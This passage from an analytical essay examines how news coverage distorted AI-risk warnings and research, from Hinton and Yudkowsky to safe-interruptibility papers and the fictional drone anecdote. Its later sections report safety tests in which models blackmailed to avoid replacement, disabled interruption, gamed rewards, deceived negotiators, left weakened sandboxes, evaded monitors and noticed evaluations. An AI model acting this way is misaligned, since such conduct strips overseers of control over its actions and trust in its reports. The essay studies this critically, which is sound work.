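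Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* corrected some of this by printing Yudkowsky's sentence with its condition. But the headline of *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, from the media news site Mediaite, also mentions a "Robot Apocalypse", and the article opens by describing "self-aware machines" ending life on Earth. An argument about indifferent software had turned into the killer-robot frame in two steps, from magazine to briefing room to website.

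Columnists had more room. On 9 April, BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quoted the central passage, about a system that does not do what people want and does not care for them. It then described such a system as "in effect waging biological warfare on us." The word "warfare" implies an enemy, which obscured the quoted passage's point that the system would act without malice.

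Yudkowsky complained most about how people treated his proposed remedy. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, he denied having called for violence or nuclear strikes. He had proposed a treaty backed by conventional airstrikes on data centers that violated it, even if the country being struck threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. His reading of his own text is correct. But he had also written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, a statement that was shocking even when reported accurately.

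### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that made systems like ChatGPT possible. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google and partly regretted his life's work. Hinton corrected one detail the same day in a tweet, reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He wrote that the reporter, Cade Metz, had implied he left to criticize Google, but that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company.

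Hinton gave his fullest account of the mechanism two days later at a conference. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton's main worry was the alignment problem, or how to make sure that AI does what people want. Hinton said somebody would eventually give these systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and a system would soon work out that more control is "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals." This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in everyday language. Hinton added that the system would not need a body, because if you can manipulate people, you "can invade a building in Washington without ever ..."

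On 2 May, though, Hinton had given the BBC a different version. In *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he imagined "some bad actor" like Russian president Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create subgoals, one of which might be "I need to get more power." In a remark reproduced in NextDraft's *Take the Hinton*, he said Putin would not hesitate to make "hyper-intelligent robots with the goal of killing Ukrainians," and that anyone who wanted the robots to do this well would let them work out how.

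These examples contain the argument: a person sets a goal, and the machine chooses means that turn out worse than the person intended. But Hinton used robot soldiers and a dictator to illustrate it, which put autonomous weapons and misaligned optimization in the same sentence. Editors had been mostly to blame for merging the two in 2015, but this time Hinton was partly to blame.

Editors still added to it:

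- Fortune (2023) described Hinton's nightmare as one "in which chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power." This moves the scene from robots to software, which is closer to his real concern, but it removes the person who made the decision and the reason a machine would want power at all.
- The Independent's *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google* has the word "robotic" above a quotation in which Hinton contrasts biological systems with digital ones.
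- The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) opens with his remark that it is as if aliens had landed and nobody had noticed because they speak such good English. The comparison is vivid, but aliens arrive with purposes of their own, whereas people train these systems.

The BBC story does best on the fifth and sixth points. It reports that Hinton thought the systems were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be," that he opposed stopping development because he thought AI would do more good than harm in the shorter term, and that he thought a pause would not work because China would take the lead. The story ends with its own image of a speeding train that may one day "start building its own tracks," a clear example of the Pandora's box frame.

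### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The one-sentence statement deliberately does not explain how AI could cause extinction. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had told The New York Times that a long menu of interventions would dilute the message. The statement therefore contained hardly any of the six points for a story to lose, and reporters who wanted to tell readers how extinction might happen had to find the answer elsewhere.

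Journalists' accounts of the risk depended heavily on which sources they used. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of the British press, reproduces the BBC's summary of four dangers that the Center for AI Safety described: chemical weapons designed with AI, misinformation, regimes using AI for surveillance and censorship, and people becoming as dependent on machines as in the film *Wall-E*. Though all four are serious, none involves an AI system pursuing a badly chosen goal. A reader of that list would conclude that "extinction from AI" means people either misusing a tool or growing feeble.

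Some retellings added a remedy. In October, Fortune (2023) described the signatories as "calling for urgent regulation," though the statement does not mention regulation. Others exaggerated the warning. TIME's June cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes a headline from that spring about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" that rise up "Like the Terminator!" That headline uses the killer-robot frame and contradicts the argument that AI could be dangerous without malice or a body.

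The table applies the six points to the four sources to check what material reporters had. Hinton's column combines his statements from the first days of May.

| Point | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's article | Hinton | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-set goal | No | Implied | Yes | No |
| Faulty specification | One adjective | Implied | Alignment problem named | No |
| Absence of malice | No | Yes | Implied | No |
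| Danger without a robot body | Implied | Yes | Yes, alongside robots | No |
| Uncertainty and timing | "Can" and "might" | Near certainty, no date | "Soon may be" | No |
| Remedy | Six-month pause, then regulation | Worldwide ban, enforced by force | None he was confident in | A "global priority" |

The two documents with the most signatures explain the least about how a disaster would happen, probably because people who disagree about that can still sign a statement that one is possible.

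### "Two years"

In early June many newspapers reported a remark by Matt Clifford, an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. According to Nerlich, he warned that within two years AI might have the power to kill "many humans". Clifford was describing what AI might be able to do, not predicting that it would do it, and killing "many humans" is far short of extinction.

Both limits were easy to lose. Nerlich describes a cartoon from that time in which one man in a pub tells another that, according to "them", AI could kill humans within two years, so at least they can stop worrying about climate change. The joke works only if everyone dies, so "many" has become "all". The cartoon kept the two-year figure because it was the only concrete detail in the story. Clifford himself was less gloomy than the cartoon suggests. A month earlier, commenting on Hinton's departure, he had told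 the BBC that the technology had "an enormous upside", provided the world invested urgently in safety and control.

The remark, as newspapers reported it, does not explain why an AI system would kill anyone. Nerlich's survey offers some evidence that such explanations rarely reached the public. Her search had found about 200 British newspaper articles on AI and existential risk, yet she writes that until she began drafting her post in June 2023 she had met the word "alignment" only in connection with car tyres. The clearest explanation she found was in the Financial Times, where the investor Ian Hogarth wrote in his April 2023 essay on "God-like AI" that researchers were trying to give such systems goals that match human values and had not solved the problem. Weiss-Blatt reports that the essay was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day, so a long article that explained the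 problem could attract readers, though the words "God-like" in the title may have helped.

### What had changed since 2015

The signatories chose the word "extinction" in 2023, so reporters could not be accused of exaggerating when they repeated it. In 2015, Popular Science had accused reporters of writing a horror story about a sober document. Hawking had used equally strong words in 2014, when he said that full AI could end the human race, but he was a physicist answering a question about his speech software. Among the 2023 signatories, Hinton and Bengio had done much of the research that the warnings concerned, and the company heads were selling products based on it.

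That gave editors a much better reason to print the warnings, but it also gave readers a new reason for suspicion, because a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it extremely powerful. CJR reported this objection alongside the statement and quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who compared the "AI bros" to a *Scooby-Doo* villain. She said they scream about a monster so that nobody looks at what they are doing, and that someone should take off the mask.

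### The dispute over the coverage

In a June editorial, the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." It called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

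The charge fits some of the four warnings better than others. It fits the extinction statement best, since company heads signed it and it commits them to nothing. Even there it is incomplete, because one of them, OpenAI's Sam Altman, had just urged Congress to regulate AI, though a critic could answer that a firm may want to help write its own rules. The charge fits the pause letter poorly, because two of the letter's four questions concern propaganda and jobs, and it called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm. Whether talk of extinction makes readers care less about present harms is a separate question, which researchers later tested by experiment.

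The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He applies a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His yardstick is commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per ten million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the species. He thinks even this limit is generous, because a one-in-ten-million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives.

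Price concludes from this that the two sides carry different burdens of proof. Those who worry need to show only that the risk is not negligible, while those who want to dismiss it must be almost sure they are right. He doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that sure. He anticipates the objection that this rule would forbid nearly everything, since anyone can invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

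Price's argument rests mostly on that answer, which depends on which experts one believes. He acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. He was also involved in the debate himself, having helped found CSER, the Cambridge center that had supported the 2015 letter. By his rule, somebody should study the risk, but the rule doesn't settle how many front pages the risk deserves or whether those front pages describe it correctly. Price covers the mechanism in a single footnote. In the preprint, Price (2023) writes that a system "might find unintended ways of achieving its assigned goals," which is a better explanation than most newspapers gave. Nature did at least publish a letter that he and a colleague wrote in reply.

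Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters quoted the warnings uncritically and seldom mentioned the two movements behind many of them. One is the rationality movement, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. The other is effective altruism, whose members try to work out where money does the most good and have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds it.

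Some reporters covering the pause letter had already asked the last question. The Reuters story carried by KSL names three funders of the Future of Life Institute and identifies one as an effective altruism group, and CNN called the institute a non-profit backed by Musk. That July, the Washington Post published an article on the movement at Stanford and other elite universities. Still, her complaint has some merit. Reuters did not explain what effective altruism is, and its list of funders omits the 2021 cryptocurrency donation that, by her account, brought the institute more than half a billion dollars. Reuters then had to correct its follow-up story, which had called the Musk Foundation the primary donor rather than a major one. At the White House, a reporter referred to Yudkowsky simply as "an expert".

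Weiss-Blatt's argument is weaker where it moves from the origins of an idea to its merits. Knowing who paid for a warning helps a reader decide how much to trust the person giving it, but it cannot show that a system with a bad objective would be harmless. She gives a fair one-sentence account of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a machine told to make diamonds uses the atoms in people to make them. She then says that such scenarios are "riddled with holes", without identifying any, and that their validity hardly matters any more. Her explanation also does not cover Hinton, who had spent his career building neural networks and said he changed his mind because of what they had begun to do.

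She also lists "nuclear exchange between nations" among the things people in this debate have suggested. Yudkowsky had accepted a risk of one but had not proposed one.

The Columbia Journalism Review argued that even if experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, their disagreement is itself a reason to cover it as an existential question. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, also supported covering the dispute. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously, and he stressed that scientists differ over whether superintelligence will ever exist.

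This is a sound argument for printing the story, but the reporter then has the difficult job of explaining what the experts disagree about, which the twenty-two-word statement did not cover. Even these two careful editors used a film as shorthand. The interviewer apologized for having Skynet in mind, and Mecklin explained superintelligence as a threat "à la Skynet."

### Warnings since 2023

Later warnings have mostly followed the pattern in the table. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. The proposed remedy is more specific than in 2023 and suggests that the problem is control, but the statement again includes no explanation of why control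 would fail.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book the same year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title nearly repeats a sentence from Yudkowsky's note of 31 March 2023 but omits its condition, "under anything remotely like present conditions," much as Doocy had omitted the conditions at the White House. An editor can therefore quote the title exactly without giving readers a reason or a qualification.

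Hinton has continued to give interviews, and the image in the headlines keeps changing. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) compares AI to an animal that may turn on its owner. This comparison is better than the Terminator because a tiger is dangerous without being evil, and nobody can be certain how the cub will behave. But a tiger is born with its appetites, so the comparison leaves out the people who chose the AI's goal.

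By December 2025 Hinton seemed to think that the warning had not been understood. He told Zhao (2025) that people "didn't seem to understand very well" the risk that AI, once smarter than they are, might not need them and might take over. He said he had left Google to warn about this. Put so briefly, his warning describes the same contest between species that Hawking had described to the BBC in 2014.

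He explains the idea better when he has more time. In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, he says that a system with the goal of getting from Britain to North America can work out for itself that it must first get to an airport. This familiar example shows how one goal produces another without invoking malice or a film. His next example is a battle robot.

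## Research papers and laboratory tests reported as machine rebellion

Hawking and Hinton gave reporters opinions about the future, which nobody can check yet. For a research paper or a laboratory test, researchers write down what they built, measured and assumed, so anyone can compare a headline with its source.

### The "kill switch" of 2016

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined what a machine learns when people keep stopping it. The paper dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favor the actions that earn the most.

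"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because its owners care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, an outdoor job is worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for staying in, so the robot learns to stay in. The owners chose the right rewards, but the robot learned from their interruptions as if they were part of the job. An agent that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it for the same reason.

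Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior rather than as a feature of the world. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, rates each action by the best move available afterwards, so a forced bad move does not lower the rating. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the move the agent actually makes next, even if it is forced, so interruptions lower the rating. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has the property they wanted and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. They did not know whether every learning method could have it. Their proofs also require the agent to keep exploring, so early in training the button must sometimes fail to work.

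Many outlets described the button as a kill switch, although it sometimes fails by design. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a later paper, lists several of the headlines among its references. Newsweek wrote that the button "could save the world", and Wired wrote that a "killswitch could prevent an AI uprising". Futurism's *Judgment Day* takes its title from the *Terminator* films. "Big red button" was Orseau and Armstrong's own phrase, but they assumed that the button already existed and designed a way of training the agent, which the headlines left out.

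The articles were often better than their headlines. TechRadar's *Don't panic* joked about a robot army marching on the world's capitals, then explained that the researchers also meant to keep AI systems from wanting to disable the button. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, said that AI does not have to be "murderous" or sentient to be dangerous, and that a machine that can learn can learn the wrong thing.

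The paper makes four of the six points in the comparison: people set the goal, the agent has no malice, the result has limits, and there is a remedy. It leaves out faulty specification because it assumes that the designers chose a correct reward, and its main example has a robot body. Wired's headline keeps only the remedy, which it presents as a device instead of a training method, and it describes an uprising although the agent in the paper has no malice.

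*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test of whether an AI agent will avoid being interrupted. In a simple simulated world, the agent may be interrupted on the way to its reward, but it earns the most by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption. Meyer's (2017) Fortune story about DeepMind's tests, *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games*, opened quite accurately, saying that the company wanted to find out whether AI systems can learn to cheat, but the headline asked whether AI "Can Break Free and Kill Us All".

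### Facebook's bargaining bots

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which described a method for teaching chatbots to negotiate. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a bot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. Against people, the best version averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, but it bargained so hard that only 57 percent of its negotiations ended in a deal.

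During this second stage the researchers let only one of the two bots learn. When both learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The paper mentions this in one sentence. Facebook went a little further in its announcement, writing that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating", so reporters did not invent that claim.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained the drift to the magazine Fast Co. Design in July: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." Repeating a word five times could mean wanting five of something. This is a harmless case of the problem in the water example. The researchers scored the bots on the deals they made but left out something else they cared about, proper English, and got bots that negotiated well but were useless for talking to people. They then changed the training to reward proper English.

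According to Snopes, the Fast Co. Design article contained no hint of doom. But it appeared the day before Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was an existential threat, and the story grew as other outlets retold it. Newslaundry, an Indian media-criticism site, traced part of its spread in *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017). Most Indian outlets had taken the story from the news agency IANS, which cited the website Tech Times, which linked to a story on Inquisitr.

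By 1 August the International Business Times had asked whether humans had "just create[d] Frankenstein", and the technology site BGR had reported that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) records that the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and that Australia's Seven News declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

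Corrections came quickly. The technology site Gizmodo published *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) on 31 July, and the BBC followed a day later. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The researchers had stopped some experiments and changed the settings. He said that if this counts as shutting down AI, every AI researcher does it each time they stop a job on a machine.

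BGR's headline left out the Facebook researchers' explanation that they had set the goal, that the reward did not include using English, and that the bots were only pursuing their scores. It presented their remedy, rewarding the bots for using English, as an emergency shutdown. The Telegraph wrote that Facebook had shut down "robots", although the bots were only software.

The headlines also missed a more troubling result. Some bots pretended to care about a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Lewis and colleagues wrote in their paper's introduction that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without any human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals. They and Facebook both reported this openly in June. It is much better evidence for the technical argument than the garbled English, because a seemingly harmless goal had produced a tactic that nobody programmed.

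### The secret language returns in 2026

Batra saw similar coverage in early 2026 of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post and people may only read. Some of its agents appeared to discuss setting up private, encrypted channels. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes a science website's headline about a threatened "total purge" of humanity. Batra told him that people keep seeing intentions in things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations."

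Kahn explains that the agents run on language models, which produce likely continuations of text, and that a request for a private channel is a likely post on a forum for bots. The models have learned from much science fiction and probably from coverage of the 2017 experiment as well. Some of the evidence was also false. A researcher who looked into the three most viral screenshots traced two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

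Kahn did not conclude that Moltbook was harmless. Its agents could act on their users' computers, so an agent that only imitated a plot might still do damage. One analysis found hidden instructions aimed at other agents in 2.6 percent of posts. The security firm Wiz found an open database containing 1.5 million access keys. Unlike the purge, these dangers were documented and already present.

### A paper that did predict catastrophe

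In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* in AI Magazine. The paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiment. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past data cannot show whether the reward tracks the state of the world or whatever number the camera reads, because the two have always agreed.

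An advanced agent could run an experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. Its reward would go up, because the reward comes through the camera. From then on, its best plan would be to control the camera and keep anybody from interfering. Like Bostrom's system that makes 32 paperclips and keeps checking the count, it would always have reason to use a little more energy for a little more security. People need that energy too, for example to grow food. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that a catastrophe was likely under several assumptions, including that the agent can form hypotheses at least as well as people do, loses little by experimenting, and can outcompete people who try to stop it.

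In September 2022, Vice ran the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". The word "will" left out the assumptions behind the paper's prediction. The paper makes at least the first three of the six points, but the headline includes none of them. The headline also named Google DeepMind, but Google told Vice that DeepMind had not been involved, that Hutter had done the work in his post at the Australian National University, and that the affiliation printed in the journal was a mistake. The prediction itself did not need a correction because it is an argument, but readers need to know its assumptions before they can dispute them.

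Nine months later Vice mentioned the paper again, describing a catastrophe as likely "if a rogue AI were to come up with unintended strategies". Vice restored the condition but called the AI "rogue" from the start, whereas in the paper it does exactly what its training rewarded.

### The drone that never killed its operator

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's conference on air combat in London. Robinson and Bridgewater's long report for the Society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covers satellites, fighter jets and procurement, and devotes a small part to Hamilton's talk. That part is headed "AI – is Skynet here already?", so the Society's own editors referred to the *Terminator* films before any newspaper did.

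Hamilton described a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone got points for destroying sites, so it got fewer points when the operator refused a strike. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said that after his team taught the drone it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send refusals. He told this as something that had happened, saying "We were training it in simulation".

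Some invented numbers show why the story is a good illustration. Suppose the drone earns 10 points per site and finds ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 70, and one that kills the operator first scores 100. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores only 50, so obeying is better. But the deduction doesn't cover the tower, so a drone that destroys the tower instead scores 100. The trainers have fixed one omission but missed another, like the owners in the water example who protected the town but forgot the farm.

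The drone is also the kind of agent that Orseau and Armstrong had worried about, because human interruptions are an obstacle to reward in its training. But the story works only if silence counts as permission. If the drone needed a "yes" for every strike, a dead operator or a broken radio would leave it with no points. The military news site The War Zone came close to this objection in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, asking how a system that needed human approval could have got around it, and why the designers had not made an attack on their own side impossible instead of only penalizing it.

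On the evening of Thursday 1 June, Vice published the story under a headline about an AI-controlled drone that goes rogue and kills its human operator. With the quotation marks that its editors soon added, the headline read "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". Channel 4 reported that the article drew tens of thousands of interactions on social media within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. Vice's notes at the foot of its article show how the story came apart:

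- At 8:37 p.m. its editors noted that they had put quotation marks around "Kills" and stressed that no real person had died.
- At 12:55 a.m. they added the Air Force's denial that it had conducted any such simulation.
- At 7:30 a.m. they added a statement from the Society. Hamilton now admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military.

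Vice also changed its headline, to "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test", as reproduced in Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023). A quick reader could still conclude that a test had happened and that the official had only described it badly. The old headline still circulated on Instagram as a screenshot. Tuquero's fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (2023) reports that an Instagram video on 2 June claimed the drone "had a mind of its own". Hamilton had made the opposite point, that the drone followed its scoring rules too well.

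An Air Force spokesperson later blamed "inaccurate reporting" in a statement to the defense news site DefenseScoop. That is unfair to the reporters, who accurately quoted the Society, which had quoted Hamilton saying "we". But Vice and The War Zone both asked his unit for comment and published before it answered. The BBC's reporter spent several hours on the Friday morning talking to defense and AI experts and, in *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, described all of them as very sceptical. A few calls to such experts on Thursday would probably have led to a different headline.

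Doubting the Air Force's denial was reasonable at first. The War Zone noted that the Air Force's press office might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Channel 4 could not check the military's internal records, but it considered the evidence strong that no such test had taken place, because the only person who had reported one had retracted the claim.

The experts then gave different answers about whether it could have happened. Hamilton still called it a "plausible outcome" that the Air Force did not need an experiment to foresee. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had set up the Pentagon's AI center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) that it could not have happened as Hamilton described, because the military's review process would have caught the problem. These positions are compatible, since Hamilton was describing what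 a badly scored system would do, while Shanahan was denying that the military would let one get that far. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer, described a safeguard to the BBC: a second computer with old-fashioned programming that can "pull the plug" on the first.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop that learning agents do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. More often they take their instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game just before it lost, so that it never lost. Orseau and Armstrong had cited the same kind of example in 2016. The Tetris example is real, but nobody died in it, which probably explains why it has never had a headline like the drone's.

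The story drew attention partly because the extinction statement had come out two days earlier. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) ends by mentioning the statement. Scharre thought the story would have interested only a few specialists a year before.

Unusually, this false story conveyed the technical argument better than most true ones did. In Vice's article, people train the drone, its score leaves out the operator's life, and it attacks to raise that score, not out of hatred. Those details cover three of the six points, and Vice's writer added a paragraph comparing the drone to Bostrom's paperclip machine. The story could not show that AI can be dangerous without a robot body, because Hamilton had chosen an armed aircraft. The first version handled uncertainty badly, since the event had not occurred, though the error began with the source. The remedy Hamilton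 asked for, a conversation about ethics, hardly came through.

The anecdote combined the killer-robot frame with the argument about a faulty goal, and this time the robot was part of the argument. It also combined two concerns that are otherwise separate. The drone began as a weapon under human control and became autonomous because of how its trainers had scored it.

When the event turned out to be false, readers had good reason to reject the argument as well. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, tried to separate the two. She told DefenseScoop she was glad that people like Hamilton worried about such a scenario, which she identified as the alignment problem, but she feared that the story had become part of "science fiction-type fears". Shanahan thought that the retractions had come quickly but had not prevented the damage. Hamilton could have made the same point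 with the agent in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which gets its highest score by disabling its own interruption. That example would not have needed a retraction, though it might not have drawn attention outside the room.

### Blackmail and escape in company tests

By 2025, AI companies were publishing results that sounded like the made-up stories of 2017. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long report on its safety tests. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model little choice but to threaten to expose the affair or accept being replaced. It made the threat in 84 percent of the runs in which its replacement supposedly shared its values. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to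 decision-makers.

In its headline, the news site TechCrunch reported that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's headline was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Both headlines present the result of one constructed test as a general habit, and TechCrunch's also suggests that real engineers had tried to remove a real system. The articles themselves are much better. Both describe the fictional company and the restricted choice, TechCrunch gives the 84 percent figure, and the BBC quotes Anthropic's statement that such behavior was "rare and difficult to elicit".

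The two descriptions are consistent because 84 percent is the rate of attempted blackmail within the test scenario, while "rare" refers to everything else the model does. How often people would meet such behavior depends on the 84 percent multiplied by the chance that the situation arises. If it arose once in a million conversations, the model would attempt blackmail in less than one conversation in a million. The chance of the situation arising grows as companies give models access to more email accounts and more authority, which is why Anthropic ran the test. News reports therefore exaggerate the present danger if they give the 84 percent without describing the scenario, but they omit the reason for the test if they say only that the behavior is rare.

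This source offers less on the six points than Hamilton's anecdote did. Anthropic showed what the model did but did not trace it to a badly written objective, so the stories had no such explanation to omit. They made very clear that a system with no body can be dangerous, since the model needed only email. They risked suggesting malice, because "blackmail" is a crime with a motive, but the word accurately describes the message the model wrote, and Anthropic used it first.

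A June 2025 follow-up by Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment*, reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55 percent of the runs where it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This weakens the usual objection to such stories, that it was only a test. Anthropic also wrote that it had seen no such behavior in actual use.

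The same questions apply to the 2026 reports about models leaving sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments in which developers test them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported both the test conditions and the rates. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the new model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for an earlier model, Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, when escaping weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In those tests, people had told the models to escape. A headline about AI "escaping" that left out the instruction would misrepresent obedience as rebellion, much as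 BGR had misrepresented a change of settings as panic.

In 2016 and 2017, a careful reader could correct a frightening headline by finding out that the event it described had never happened. That check is still useful, as Moltbook's fake screenshots show, but it is no longer enough, because the models did write the threats and did reach outside the sandbox. Readers now also need to know what the researchers set up, what they told the model to do, and how often it did what the headline described. Regulators have begun to ask AI companies about safety incidents, and they need the same details to tell a test result from an incident.

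Omitting a test's conditions can make a story less alarming. Help Net Security also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. In the British institute's test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A headline that reported only the fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent would be accurate, but it would leave out the main reason to treat the drop with caution.

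## Content analyses of news text and pictures

The bargaining bots, the drone and the extinction statement became famous because the stories about them were striking, so they are not a representative sample of AI news. Researchers measure how common such stories are with content analysis, in which they define a body of news, write rules for labeling it, and count the results. Since 2016 many teams have done this for AI, and they have mostly found news about business, products and research. In most of their samples, hopeful articles outnumber worried ones.

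### Four ways to count

Some methods of analysis treat the hypothetical headlines "AI could wipe out millions of jobs, experts warn" and "AI could wipe out millions of people, experts warn" as the same, even though the first is about unemployment and the second is about mass death.

Sentiment analysis scores a text on a scale from negative to positive. A simple program adds up the values of words on a list. If "wipe out" is worth minus 2 and "warn" minus 1, headlines that warn AI could wipe out jobs and headlines that warn it could wipe out people both score minus 3, because "jobs" and "people" are neutral words. Newer programs learn from texts that people have labeled, so they handle context better, but they still use a single scale, which doesn't separate fear of losing a job from fear of extinction.

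A dictionary count starts from a list of words that stand for a concern. It is quick and easy to repeat, but it finds only the words on the list. A researcher who counted "robot" and "Terminator" would miss both headlines and collect many stories about factory robots and robot vacuum cleaners. FrameNet, a more elaborate dictionary, lists types of situation and the roles in them. The word "warn" belongs to its Warning frame, which has a speaker (here the experts) and a message. These semantic frames describe single sentences, unlike the frames Entman wrote about. Software can use them to count how often somebody warns about AI, but it would count both headlines as the same kind of warning, because the danger is described in the message.

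A topic model sorts articles into groups that use similar words, without a list made in advance. It would probably separate the two stories, because the one about jobs would also mention wages and employers. But it might not separate an article that ridicules the idea of a robot uprising from one that takes it seriously, because both use much the same words. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, built topic models from millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, using a technique that takes account of the words around each word. They then interviewed 57 AI professionals about the topics, rather than treating the topics as findings in themselves.

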